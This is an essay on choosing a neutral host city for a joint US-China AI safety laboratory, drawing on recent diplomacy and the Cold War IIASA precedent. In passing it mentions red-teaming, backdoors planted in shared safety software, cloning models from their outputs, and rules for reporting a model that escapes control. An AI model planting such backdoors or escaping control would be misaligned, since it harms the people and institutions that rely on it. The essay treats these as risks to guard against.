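# Neutral host cities for an international AI safety laboratory: Geneva, Zurich, Vienna and Singapore

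## What the laboratory would do and why its site matters

An international AI safety laboratory is a jointly funded body, with staff from several countries, that studies how to make advanced AI systems safe. No such laboratory yet has both the United States and China as members. Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada have founded their own AI safety institutes, and researchers have been proposing a shared one since at least 2023.

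The laboratory would mostly work on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China make the strongest of these, with China slightly behind, according to the Straits Times article *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, treat the two countries as essential to any agreement on AI, and the same reasoning applies to a laboratory. If Beijing regards the laboratory's findings as American work, they will do little to change what Chinese companies build, and American companies will respond similarly if Washington regards the findings as Chinese work.

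Both powers therefore have to accept the site, or at least prefer a joint laboratory there to none. The cities with the most AI researchers are in one of the two countries or, like London, in a close ally of one. Neither power has as obvious a reason to refuse Geneva, Zurich, Vienna or Singapore, but fewer frontier researchers live in those cities. Choosing a site therefore means deciding how much research strength is worth giving up for one that both powers accept.

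### Where the idea comes from

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) contains an early and fairly concrete version of the idea. The authors, who worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, described four bodies that might be worth founding. The closest to a laboratory is the AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and on ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France, whose members include both the United States and China. The Project would have a lot of computing power, its own engineers, and access to advanced models under agreements with the companies that develop them. Companies and states may spend too little on safety research because it is a public good, and the authors hoped that the Project's size and standing would attract people who would otherwise work on something else.

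Ho and colleagues were not sure the laboratory would work. Safety research may go best close to the people who build the models, and a separate institution would pull researchers away from them, though dual appointments might reduce this problem. The companies might also refuse to give adequate access. Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments to lead, together with AI companies and civil society groups, and wanted broad membership "in the long run". A laboratory that includes both the American and Chinese governments from the start is harder to found than the one they proposed. They did not name a city for theirs.

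Most later plans are called "CERN for AI", but they differ widely. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) separates five concepts and finds no consistent opinion on form, function or purpose. *CERN for AI*, from the think tank CFG, proposes a European body that would build models so that Europe need not rely on foreign companies. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that this would probably require about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips. Such a project is meant to compete at the frontier and has no particular use for American or Chinese members. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* reports that Switzerland, although it hosts the original CERN, may have only a limited part in the European Union's version because it is not a member state.

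Elliot Jones, in an essay for the London institute Chatham House, considers a version that would coordinate and conduct safety research, and explains what it would gain from a legal form like CERN's. CERN's member states founded it by a convention, which makes it an intergovernmental organization. It has privileges and immunities (roughly, the host's police and courts cannot enter its premises or seize its papers without its consent), and governments fund it directly. Jones thinks this gives CERN more insulation from political pressure than even a national laboratory can have. Each member state has one vote in CERN's council, so no single state can take it over.

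He also considers the council's power to suspend a country's observer status a protection. The council used that power against Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. But this laboratory is meant to keep two rivals in the same building, so the example looks more like a warning. Beijing could reasonably fear being outvoted by America's allies on the council, and Washington might fear being outvoted if the membership were very wide. Intergovernmental status protects the laboratory from its host much better than it protects one member from the others.

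Some people who care about AI safety doubt that such a laboratory is worth the effort. Miles Brundage, who favours the idea, concedes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that it has a low "policy readiness level", meaning that nobody has written a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and states. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is harsher. It argues that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will much more than research, and that the versions of the plan that would help are probably unrealistic. It proposes starting with a treaty that sets red lines, followed by an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If that is right, the laboratory should wait, but the site problem would remain because an inspectorate for AI would also need a home that both powers accept, and probably a good deal of confidential access.

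### Three kinds of laboratory

What a city has to offer depends on what the laboratory does there all day, and the proposals contain at least three different answers.

An **assessment body** reviews published evidence and holds no secrets. Ho and colleagues describe one called the Commission on Frontier AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They note that 234 scientists from 66 states wrote a recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. Such authors keep their jobs at home, so the site needs only a secretariat, meeting rooms and a government that admits delegates from every country. The work takes little computing power and no access to closed models. Its difficulties are the thin literature on the risks of advanced AI and governments' temptation to bend the conclusions. *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence* (Kohler, Oberholzer and Zahn, 2019) urged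 Switzerland to support a UN panel to assess the rise of AI. The UN now has one, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, so a new assessment body would have to explain what it adds. The panel's first thematic brief came out on 21 September 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026).

An **open research institute** does its own safety research on openly available models and publishes the results. Its staff have to live in the city or move there, because the work depends on researchers and engineers seeing each other daily. They also need computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that large-scale computing often requires thousands of specialized chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. An institute that studies existing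 models needs much less computing power than a company that trains new ones, and its staff can use chips in another city over a network. It would keep few secrets, perhaps only findings too dangerous to publish.

The drawback is that an open institute works behind the frontier, though how much this matters depends on the research. Ho and colleagues point out that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a model, requires the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself) but may not require the newest model. They add that models at the frontier a year ago are now outdated and widely available. Such an institute could therefore do serious work on how models function and how to train them more safely, but it could not tell two governments whether a system that a company plans to release next month is dangerous.

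A **testing laboratory** examines unreleased or closed models under confidential access, which makes it by far the hardest kind to place. Ho and colleagues list what outsiders with access might do: copy the weights, clone the model by collecting its outputs, or learn enough about its design and training to rebuild it. The danger in the host city depends on the type of access. Ho and colleagues think testers can develop evaluations and do red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) through an API, a connection for sending queries to a model that stays on the company's own machines. The secrets on site would then be the tests, the results and the login credentials. Jones reports a more worrying view, that effective access for designing evaluations may require the ability to copy the model. In that case, the weights might have to be kept in the host city, on guarded computers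 powerful enough to run them.

Testing models through an API also has problems. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of taking the output of American frontier models to imitate them. The Straits Times reported that China called the charge groundless. The dispute would make American companies and officials wary of Chinese colleagues who send thousands of queries to an unreleased American model. Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership as one remedy, but that would not help a laboratory meant to include both countries. A joint testing laboratory would have to rely on their other suggestions: siloed information, structured access and internal review of what leaves the building. Jones notes that the companies can also decline to take part unless a law compels them.

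One city does not have to meet all of a laboratory's needs. An international body's seat is its legal headquarters, and it can have more than one host state, meaning a country where it has its seat or its laboratories. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) describes how CERN has its headquarters in Geneva, operates on both sides of the Franco-Swiss border and works under agreements with two host states. An AI laboratory could put its council in Geneva and its researchers in Zurich. It could also be a network with no main site, an option left open in the announcement of *CERN for AI*, a debate at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). A network would suit an assessment body well enough, but a testing laboratory would have to guard every extra site.

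### Why it cannot simply go where the researchers are

San Francisco would be the natural choice for research because OpenAI and Anthropic are there, but the American government would decide which Chinese scientists received visas, and American law would govern the site except where a treaty said otherwise. A site in Beijing or Shanghai would give China the same control. The American government also seems unlikely to approve confidential access to American models in either city after the accusations of September 2026, and China's plan to base an AI cooperation organization in Shanghai would make a laboratory there look like a Chinese project. London has Google DeepMind and a strong government institute, but Britain is a NATO member and one of America's closest intelligence partners, which is probably enough for China to object to a testing laboratory there.

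All of this is inference about what governments would do, and it applies less to open work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) counts co-authors on AI safety papers. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, but China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign collaborators for American researchers and has remained the largest since. Scientists from the two countries can evidently work together without a neutral city, but a joint institution with public money and perhaps closed models would need their governments' consent.

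### The four cities

**Geneva** houses CERN, the International Telecommunication Union and the European headquarters of the United Nations. It hosted the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 and will host a global AI summit in June 2027, with CERN's former director-general, Fabiola Gianotti, as the Swiss government's delegate, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*.

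**Zurich** is about three hours from Geneva by train and has far fewer diplomats. Its strength is research. It is home to ETH Zurich, the federal technical university, and several American AI companies have offices there. ETH also runs the national supercomputer, Alps, which is in Lugano, in southern Switzerland.

**Vienna** is the capital of Austria, which is neutral like Switzerland but belongs to the European Union. It is one of the four UN headquarters cities, and it hosts the IAEA and the CTBTO, the organization that monitors for nuclear tests.

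**Singapore** is a city-state that practises non-alignment, a policy of not siding wholly with any great power, but it is not legally neutral and has no UN headquarters. Washington and Beijing are both looking for AI partners in its region, as CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) describes.

*A Politically Neutral Hub for AI Research* (Fischer and Wenger, 2019) proposed a hub in Switzerland for the responsible development of AI. More recently, *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* suggested holding quarterly government talks in a neutral country, "preferably Switzerland", though talks need much less from a host than a laboratory does. The writer of the China newsletter Sinocism drafted that proposal with the help of an AI model.

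On 28 October 2026 Austria formally proposed a UN centre for AI in Vienna, which would be close to such a laboratory. State Secretary Alexander Pröll presented the plan at an online meeting that Finland and Norway convened, as Kleine Zeitung reported in *Österreich will KI-Zentrum der Vereinten Nationen nach Wien holen*. Switzerland and Singapore seem to have made no comparable offer, although Krone, in *Chancellor Wants to Bring UN AI Center to Vienna*, describes Geneva as the rival with a head start.

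The Austrian plan is still an outline. According to 5min.at's *Österreich will KI-Zentrum der Vereinten Nationen nach Wien holen*, the centre could supply technical expertise for evaluating AI models, for standards and for measures that build trust between states. The evaluation work suggests a testing laboratory, but it is unclear from what has been published so far whether the centre would have access to closed models or only advise those who do. Krone reports that the government has not said how large the centre would be or who would pay for it. Austria plans to finish a concept in 2027 and submit it to the UN Global Dialogue. The opposition Greens say it is a good idea to make Vienna a place for cooperation on AI, but complain in *Zorba/Grüne zu Stocker* (2026) that Austria still lacks the supervisory authority that EU law has required for over a year.

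A larger gap is that the United States and China were not among the endorsers of the appeal to which Austria was responding. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched that appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on 21 September. Its proposals include a possible new international institution. Twenty-two political leaders endorsed the appeal, including Singapore's prime minister, according to Hindustan Times in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

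## How two rivals come to accept the same site

Endorsements from twenty-two other leaders do little for a joint laboratory while the United States and China stay away. If either government dislikes the site, it can stop the project simply by keeping its money, its scientists and its companies' models at home. Each country therefore has a veto over the site, and the city that looks best overall may be one that one of them will not accept.

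### The condition for accepting a site

Take one power and one site. The power expects some benefit *B* from a joint laboratory there, such as better safety research or more influence over how its rival tests models. It also expects some loss *L*: the cost of each thing that could go wrong, multiplied by its probability. Its outside option, what it would do if no joint laboratory existed, has a value *O*. The power accepts the site if

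*B* − *L* ≥ *O*

A site is acceptable only if it meets this condition for both powers, calculated with each power's own numbers. A large gain for one power does not make up for a shortfall for the other.

The table below uses invented numbers. Site A is a leading research city in a country allied with the United States, site B is a neutral city with a fair number of researchers, and site C is a neutral city with hardly any. The outside option is worth 4 points to the United States and 3 to China.

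| Site | United States (*B* − *L*) | China (*B* − *L*) | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 − 1 = 8 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 5 | China refuses |
| B | 7 − 2 = 5 | 7 − 3 = 4 | 4.5 | Both accept |
| C | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 3.5 | The United States refuses |

Site A would win any ranking that adds up or averages the scores, but China does better by staying at home, which is worth 3 points to it. Site C is safe enough for both powers, but its research is too weak to make joining worthwhile for the United States. A city can therefore lose the laboratory because its talent pool is small, even if nobody objects to the city on political grounds.

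The result also depends on how sensitive the research is and on each power's outside option. If the research were less sensitive, so that China's expected loss at site A fell from 6 to 3, both powers would prefer A to B. If the value of the American outside option rose from 4 to 6, perhaps because direct talks with Beijing were going well, the Americans would refuse B and no site would be acceptable to both powers.

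This arithmetic leaves out compensation. At site A the United States is 4 points better off than with no laboratory and China is 1 point worse off, so the United States could in principle offer China something else in exchange for its consent. The members of ITER, the fusion project, did roughly this in 2005. The European Union, China and Russia wanted the reactor at Cadarache in France, while Japan, South Korea and the United States preferred Rokkasho in Japan. Japan gave way in return for the right to propose the director-general, a generous share of the staff posts and European money for fusion research in Japan.

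China thus put money into a laboratory in a NATO country, which suggests that neutrality matters less when the work involves few secrets. It is harder to see what would compensate the United States for the theft of an unreleased model.

### What each power fears to lose

Protecting secrets probably matters more to the Americans, whose leading companies keep their best models closed. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that China's models are almost all open source. China's secrets would therefore lie more in its chips, its unreleased work and the weak points of its networks.

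The United States and China both worry about control over staff. Chinese law obliges citizens to help the country's intelligence services when asked, and American officials would assume that some Chinese staff had been asked. Beijing has to consider that its best researchers may take jobs at American companies and not come home.

Each country also worries that the other's laws could restrict its people's movements. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States, and she could not leave Canada for nearly three years. A Chinese scientist posted to any country that extradites people to America might fear the same. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* describes a recent American warning that new Chinese rules might prevent some companies' managers and employees from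 entering or leaving China.

Prestige is harder to price, but neither government wants to look like the junior partner in the other's project.

These fears are stronger for some kinds of work than for others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* identifies four risks of joint safety research. Such research could speed up dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other sensitive technology, or give someone a chance to do deliberate harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The paper then considers how far each risk applies to four areas of work.

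Research on verification is fairly safe for rivals to do together. It develops ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Rivals can often check a claim without revealing anything beyond it, although inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware and security. Researchers could guard against backdoors by developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are also relatively safe because they mostly contain what both sides already know.

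Sharing infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster built for safety research can also be used for other work. Evaluations, which test what a model can do, are riskier too, because a rival can use good testers' techniques for drawing out a model's best performance to improve its own models. Joint tests may also require privileged access to the models. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, similarly argues that the two countries could compare how they organize red teams but should not explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data.

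The paper's ratings are based on judgment rather than measurement, but they fit the three kinds of laboratory quite well. An assessment body resembles the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which a British ministry led in 2024. The United States and China both contributed to it, and neither insisted on a neutral country. An open research institute could work on verification and protocols. A testing laboratory would work on evaluations, where the expected loss is largest.

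The paper covers kinds of work, not where the work is done. A backdoor does as much damage in Vienna as in London, and a Chinese researcher who learns an American testing technique in Zurich can use it in Shanghai. A neutral host can reduce the fears about law, staff and prestige because its government issues the visas, its police investigate thefts and its flag flies over the building. It can do much less to stop people from leaving with what they have learned.

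### Whether the host has to be impartial

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that a biased mediator can be more credible than an impartial one. If this also applies to hosts, the best one may lean towards one of the two powers, even though a neutral host seems the natural choice.

In Kydd's model, two sides bargain, and one does not know whether its opponent would fight rather than accept a poor offer. A mediator knows more and can pass the information on. A mediator who cares only about avoiding a fight will warn that the opponent would fight, whether or not this is true, because the warning would lead the listener to make a concession. The listener understands this and ignores the warning. A mediator who also wants the listener to do well would tell it if the opponent were bluffing, so the listener can believe this mediator's warnings. The mediator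 must therefore be biased towards the side it advises for its warnings to be credible.

Most of this does not apply to host states. A mediator supplies information, whereas a host supplies territory, police, courts and visas, all of which it can use to favour a friend. Beijing has no reason to be reassured by a host that leans towards Washington, since that host might let American intelligence into the building or turn away Chinese staff. China needs the host to refrain from such favours, which is different from needing to believe what it says. Kydd's later article, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), gives impartial mediators a larger role when the problem is whether each side can trust the other to cooperate, which is closer to the laboratory's situation.

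One part of the argument still holds, and it is a problem for all four candidates. A city that wants the laboratory for its jobs and reputation is like a mediator who wants peace at any price. If somebody stole test results, the host would be tempted to play down the theft so that neither power left. Both powers would know this, so the host's assurances would carry little weight. Washington might trust Singapore's security services more than Austria's because they have worked with American ones for years, but Beijing would then discount what the Singaporean services said.

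The laboratory could avoid this problem by using two inspectors who each favour one side, instead of one neutral inspector. An American and a Chinese security officer would both have full access to the logs. Each would report to their own government, which would have reason to believe them. Kydd's theory is more useful for choosing such officers than for choosing the city.

### Where the two governments have met

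The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the Americans were disappointed. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the delegations were mismatched, with the United States sending technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, and China sending political and foreign policy officials. Singer adds that the Chinese side wanted the United States to lift its export controls on chips, whereas the Americans had come to discuss extreme risks. No host could have resolved this disagreement over what the talks were about. That November, President Biden and President Xi did agree that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

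In 2025 the United States and China talked mainly about trade. After each had raised tariffs on the other to extraordinary levels, their negotiators met in Geneva in May, London in June, Stockholm in July, Madrid in September and Kuala Lumpur in October. President Trump and Xi then agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea. All these meetings took place in third countries, but Switzerland was the only host with permanent neutrality. Britain, Sweden and Spain belong to NATO and South Korea is an American ally, so Beijing evidently does not require a neutral host for talks.

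The pattern changed in 2026. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and agreed to open an AI dialogue and found a Board of Trade. Their negotiators met in the United States in September, apparently in New York, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. The presidents met again in November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, and Sky News Arabia reports that they plan a fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

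China and the United States have certainly held one round of their AI dialogue, during the September trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports from Taiwan that it was chaired by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also run the trade negotiations. A few days later the two presidents agreed to make the dialogue regular and set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) dated the next round to November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported much the same from the White House, which now calls AI "super intelligence".

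It is less clear whether that second round has taken place. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, but this was apparently not the second round, because Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described that round as due on 24 November. UDN gave the date as 27 November and named no city. Neither government seems to have announced that the round took place.

Any of the four candidate cities would be suitable for talks between the two countries. Only Geneva appears in this record of AI and trade talks, where it is listed twice, but senior officials from the two countries also met in Zurich in 2021 and 2023 and in Vienna in 2023, and their defence ministers met in Singapore in 2024.

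### Meetings and laboratories

If American and Chinese officials are comfortable in each other's cities, they may not need neutral ground. The Board of Trade, for example, is a standing body with no home in a third country. Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports that its working group on agriculture held its first meeting in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. A sceptic could reasonably ask why cooperation on AI safety needs a neutral site if cooperation on trade does not.

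A site that two rivals accept for a meeting may not be acceptable for a laboratory, partly because a meeting is temporary. The delegates bring their own interpreters and computers, take their papers home, and can hold the next round elsewhere if the host behaves badly. A laboratory would stay for decades. Its researchers would live in the host city with their families, and a testing laboratory would have to store its secrets there overnight. Once the two powers had paid for buildings and moved people, leaving would be expensive, and a host that was also a member could exploit this in every later dispute.

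Two rivals can take turns hosting meetings. Meetings in Beijing, Washington, Shenzhen and Miami in a single year are a fairly even exchange, so neither side looks like the one that always travels. But a laboratory with guarded computers cannot move back and forth, and a site in either country would give that country the prestige of hosting permanently.

The choice of site may also depend on the state of relations. China and the United States met in third countries in 2025, when tariffs were at their worst, and began to visit each other after the Busan truce. These meetings are too few to support a firm conclusion, and two of the locations were settled in advance because China chairs APEC this year and the United States chairs the G20. Still, a laboratory has to keep working when relations are bad, and the truce expires on 10 January 2027.

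Two laboratories, one in each country, would avoid the siting problem. MacCarthy and Schonander favour something similar. Borrowing from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, they recommend "parallel" work, in which each government shares its methods but neither makes its own precautions depend on the other's. This might be enough for writing protocols or defining an AI incident. But researchers would lose the daily contact that an open institute depends on, and neither half of a divided testing laboratory could be sure that the other had reported its results honestly. A neutral site is worthwhile mainly where people from both countries have to work together in person.

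### What each power could do instead

The more the two governments achieve by talking directly, the less they need a laboratory. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges are part of the work an international laboratory would do.

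So far, however, the dialogue has produced little. Berkowitz notes that nobody has made clear what kind of incident would justify using the new channel. Bessent also announced that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the summit mentions this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump has also promised "joint guardrails" on AI without giving further details. The dialogue may become more useful, but for now it is a modest outside option that depends heavily on good relations between the two presidents.

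The AI talks between China and the United States could also help to create a laboratory. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary that draws on people close to the Chinese negotiators, predicted that the next round would work towards a common classification of AI risks and rules for reporting a model that escapes control. If the two governments agreed on these, they would soon need technical staff whom both trusted to classify incidents.

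National institutes are a better substitute for a joint testing laboratory, particularly for the United States. American government testers can examine American models by agreement with the companies, and they can download most Chinese models without permission. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A joint laboratory would therefore give the United States little access it doesn't already have.

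Beijing is in nearly the opposite position. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos, a model that finds unknown flaws in software, and they consider Chinese access to the newest American models politically impossible. Chinese testers are capable enough. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark of Anthropic called the results similar to his company's. But Chinese testers cannot run these evaluations on a closed model without access to it.

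China would thus gain more from a testing laboratory than the United States would, and would risk fewer secrets. In terms of the acceptance condition, Washington has the smaller *B*, the larger *L* and probably the higher *O*, so an American veto is the greater concern. A joint laboratory could offer Washington tests that Chinese companies adopt because Chinese scientists helped to write them, but an open research institute could provide much of that benefit without access to closed models.

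China has another alternative in the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 with Shanghai as its headquarters. It now has 29 founding signatories, but the United States is not among them. The organization gives Beijing much of the prestige it might otherwise seek in a joint laboratory, on its own territory and with a membership it helped to assemble. It does not give Chinese scientists access to American models or colleagues, so it competes more with an assessment body than with the other two kinds of laboratory.

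### Global governance and the choice of city

The two governments also disagree about whether a global body for AI should exist. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reports. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Since Trump is willing to agree on guardrails with Xi directly, the United States seems to object to global authority over AI rather than to every arrangement with China.

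Beijing wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supported the idea of an international institution within the UN framework. In October 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on China and the United States to discuss rules and standards that would apply worldwide, according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). More recently, China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement supporting a UN role in governing military AI, as El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports.

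The United States would reject a laboratory with the power to regulate, whichever city hosted it. MacCarthy and Schonander think that even a wider forum should remain strictly non-regulatory, which is probably the most that the United States would accept. China might also accept a non-regulatory body if other countries could join, since it would otherwise have to explain to the signatories in Shanghai why it had made a private arrangement with the United States.

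The UN presence in Geneva and Vienna should appeal to Beijing but may make Washington suspicious of anything founded there. A laboratory in Zurich or Singapore would look more like a research institute and less like the beginning of a world regulator. UN affiliation matters more than the choice of city, though, because CERN has worked in Geneva for seventy years without belonging to the UN. Austria could offer the same arrangement in Vienna, but it has proposed a UN centre, the version Washington is most likely to refuse.

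## What Cold War science bodies in Vienna and Geneva show

The closest precedents for a joint AI laboratory on neutral ground date from the Cold War. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) and the IAEA are in or near Vienna, and CERN is in Geneva. Zurich and Singapore hosted nothing comparable. IIASA is the most useful precedent because the United States and the Soviet Union founded it so that their researchers could work in the same building.

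### How an East-West institute came to Laxenburg

Systems analysis uses mathematical models to study large problems with many interacting parts, such as energy supply or air pollution. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson approved the idea of an East-West institute for such problems, as one of several "bridge-building" measures towards the Soviet bloc. McDonald (1998), in *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide*, tells the history of the institute, IIASA, from American documents and interviews with many of the founders. He worked there himself and judges it a success, but also reports its failures in some detail.

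The Americans did not want Vienna at first. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser who conducted the early talks for Johnson, heard in Western capitals that neutral cities had too few good researchers. In August 1967 he asked the White House whether it would object to London or Paris, and it did not. Two years later his team asked American academics where they would be willing to work, and Vienna ranked very low. McDonald cites only four replies, too few to represent American academics in general, but the institute would depend on attracting such people.

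Moscow does not seem to have insisted on neutral ground either. In July 1969 Bundy and his Soviet counterpart, Jermen Gvishiani, agreed orally that the institute would be in Britain, with an American director and a Soviet chairman of its council. By May 1970 the Soviet side was pressing for Vienna instead. Neutrality was one of its reasons, along with the short distance, the low cost of living, the international organizations already in the city, the rarity of strikes, and the building and tax treatment Austria was offering.

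Britain, France, Italy and West Germany had made offers too. West Germany came to support Vienna in 1971, and by October only Austria and France were still competing. The French site was a former NATO headquarters at Fontainebleau, full of historic rooms. Howard Raiffa, the Harvard professor who became the first director, recalls in IIASA's *Founding of institute* that he asked whether the staff could put up blackboards and install computers, and was told they had to leave everything as it was. France withdrew Fontainebleau early in 1972 because the estimated renovation cost kept rising.

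A legal difficulty also counted against France. The Soviet Union wanted East Germany as a member, but the United States did not recognize it, so the founders made IIASA nongovernmental. Its members would be academies of science and similar bodies, but governments would fund it. In IIASA's *A systems analysis legacy spanning 50 years*, Raiffa calls this solution lucky and admits that nobody was very clear what it meant. Austria was willing to exempt such an institute from taxes and customs duties. France would have needed a treaty to do the same, and neither the United States nor West Germany would sign one alongside East Germany. In September 1972 a divided working group chose Laxenburg, a small town just south of Vienna with a former imperial palace.

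Neutrality thus helped Austria's bid, but money and a flexible legal arrangement seem to have decided the outcome. Switzerland or Singapore could compete on both.

### How the two powers shared control

The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to pay a third of a $3 million budget, and the other members divided the rest equally. Gvishiani became chairman of the council and Raiffa became director. Raiffa's successor, Roger Levien, was also American.

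IIASA's founders wanted neither bloc to be able to outvote the other. The draft charter of October 1971 required three-quarters of the founding members to support a decision. IIASA began with twelve members, seven from the West (counting Japan) and five from the Soviet bloc, so neither side would have had the nine votes needed. McDonald writes that in practice the council decided nearly everything by consensus. A similar three-quarters rule at an AI laboratory would keep America's allies from outvoting Beijing.

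Shared control was also slow. Every cheque Raiffa signed needed a second signature from his Soviet deputy, who was often in Moscow while Raiffa was in Massachusetts. Bundy, by then president of the Ford Foundation, helped arrange a private fund that Raiffa could spend at once and ask the council to refill later. At the first council meeting, Gvishiani dealt with another source of delay by announcing that English would be the only official language. When a Soviet delegate began to speak in Russian, Gvishiani interrupted him after one sentence.

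### What the institute studied and who worked there

The founders agreed early to keep military and strategic questions off the agenda, and IIASA did no confidential research. Raiffa favoured long-term problems, which he thought governments were less likely to interfere with, and set up a group on mathematical methods as a refuge in case they did. In 1974 he proposed a summer exercise on the economics of deep-sea mining, a subject of the ongoing Law of the Sea negotiations, but the council rejected it as too political. The Eastern members and Japan also wanted their national organizations to approve publications in advance, but they settled for a disclaimer that the views were the authors' own.

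An open research institute for AI could adopt most of these rules, but the caution about negotiations would be a greater drawback for it than it was for IIASA. Verification is one of the safer subjects for the two powers to study together, and research on it is useful mainly because governments might one day negotiate an agreement that needs it.

Raiffa could not rely on a local supply of systems analysts, so he recruited abroad. Early on he attracted George Dantzig, a pioneer of linear programming, and the economist Tjalling Koopmans. Each well-known recruit made the next one easier to attract, and some of these scientists brought their best students. Raiffa gave every researcher a fixed-term contract. He doubted that good Westerners would settle in Laxenburg for life, and he would have had to balance any permanent Western appointments with Eastern ones, whose quality he could not judge.

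Salaries followed those in France, Italy and West Germany, which made them attractive to British and Eastern European researchers but not to Americans. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) therefore funded salary supplements for selected Americans. Raiffa at first had to choose Soviet staff from lists that the Soviet member organization drew up. Some early appointments were disastrous, according to McDonald, but within about three years the lists were gone and the directors were beginning to ask for people by name.

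IIASA no longer has much trouble finding applicants. It received over 3,000 applications for 30 vacancies, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A good institute can evidently attract researchers to a town where few of them lived before. How far this applies to AI is uncertain, because Raiffa did not have to compete for researchers with private companies that paid many times more.

### How the American government left and American scientists stayed

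Raiffa assumed that some of his staff had links to intelligence services and decided to tolerate them. The institute had no secrets to find, and to show this he kept no confidential files and never locked his office. McDonald thinks that the suspected Soviet and East European agents were mostly there to watch their own countrymen. But even an unproven allegation could do damage. In 1981 the British magazine *Now!* accused Arkady Belozerov, the Soviet official in charge of IIASA's external relations, of spying on oil exploration in the North Sea. Belozerov denied it, resigned and went home.

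By then Ronald Reagan was president, and his administration preferred to put pressure on the Soviet Union. Its first budget halved the NSF's money for international programmes, and the NSF chose to stop paying for IIASA. The stated reasons were other priorities, a lack of Soviet reciprocity and poor research. Congress restored the money. The administration removed it again from the next budget and added national security to the reasons. Congress still disagreed with the first three. It doubted the evidence on security but left that question to the president.

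The National Academy of Sciences, the American member, read the classified documents and still wanted to stay. In March 1982 George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, replied that the withdrawal of support was final. He complained of Soviet abuse of the institute and said that continuing would be inappropriate given martial law in Poland.

The spying allegations gave the administration an argument that Congress was reluctant to overrule, but they were probably not the main cause of the withdrawal. The first attempt to cut funding did not mention security, and the policy that had produced IIASA had already ended by 1981. McDonald found that in the 1990s people were still arguing about the classified record. Some thought it fully justified the withdrawal, while others thought it an embarrassment to American intelligence.

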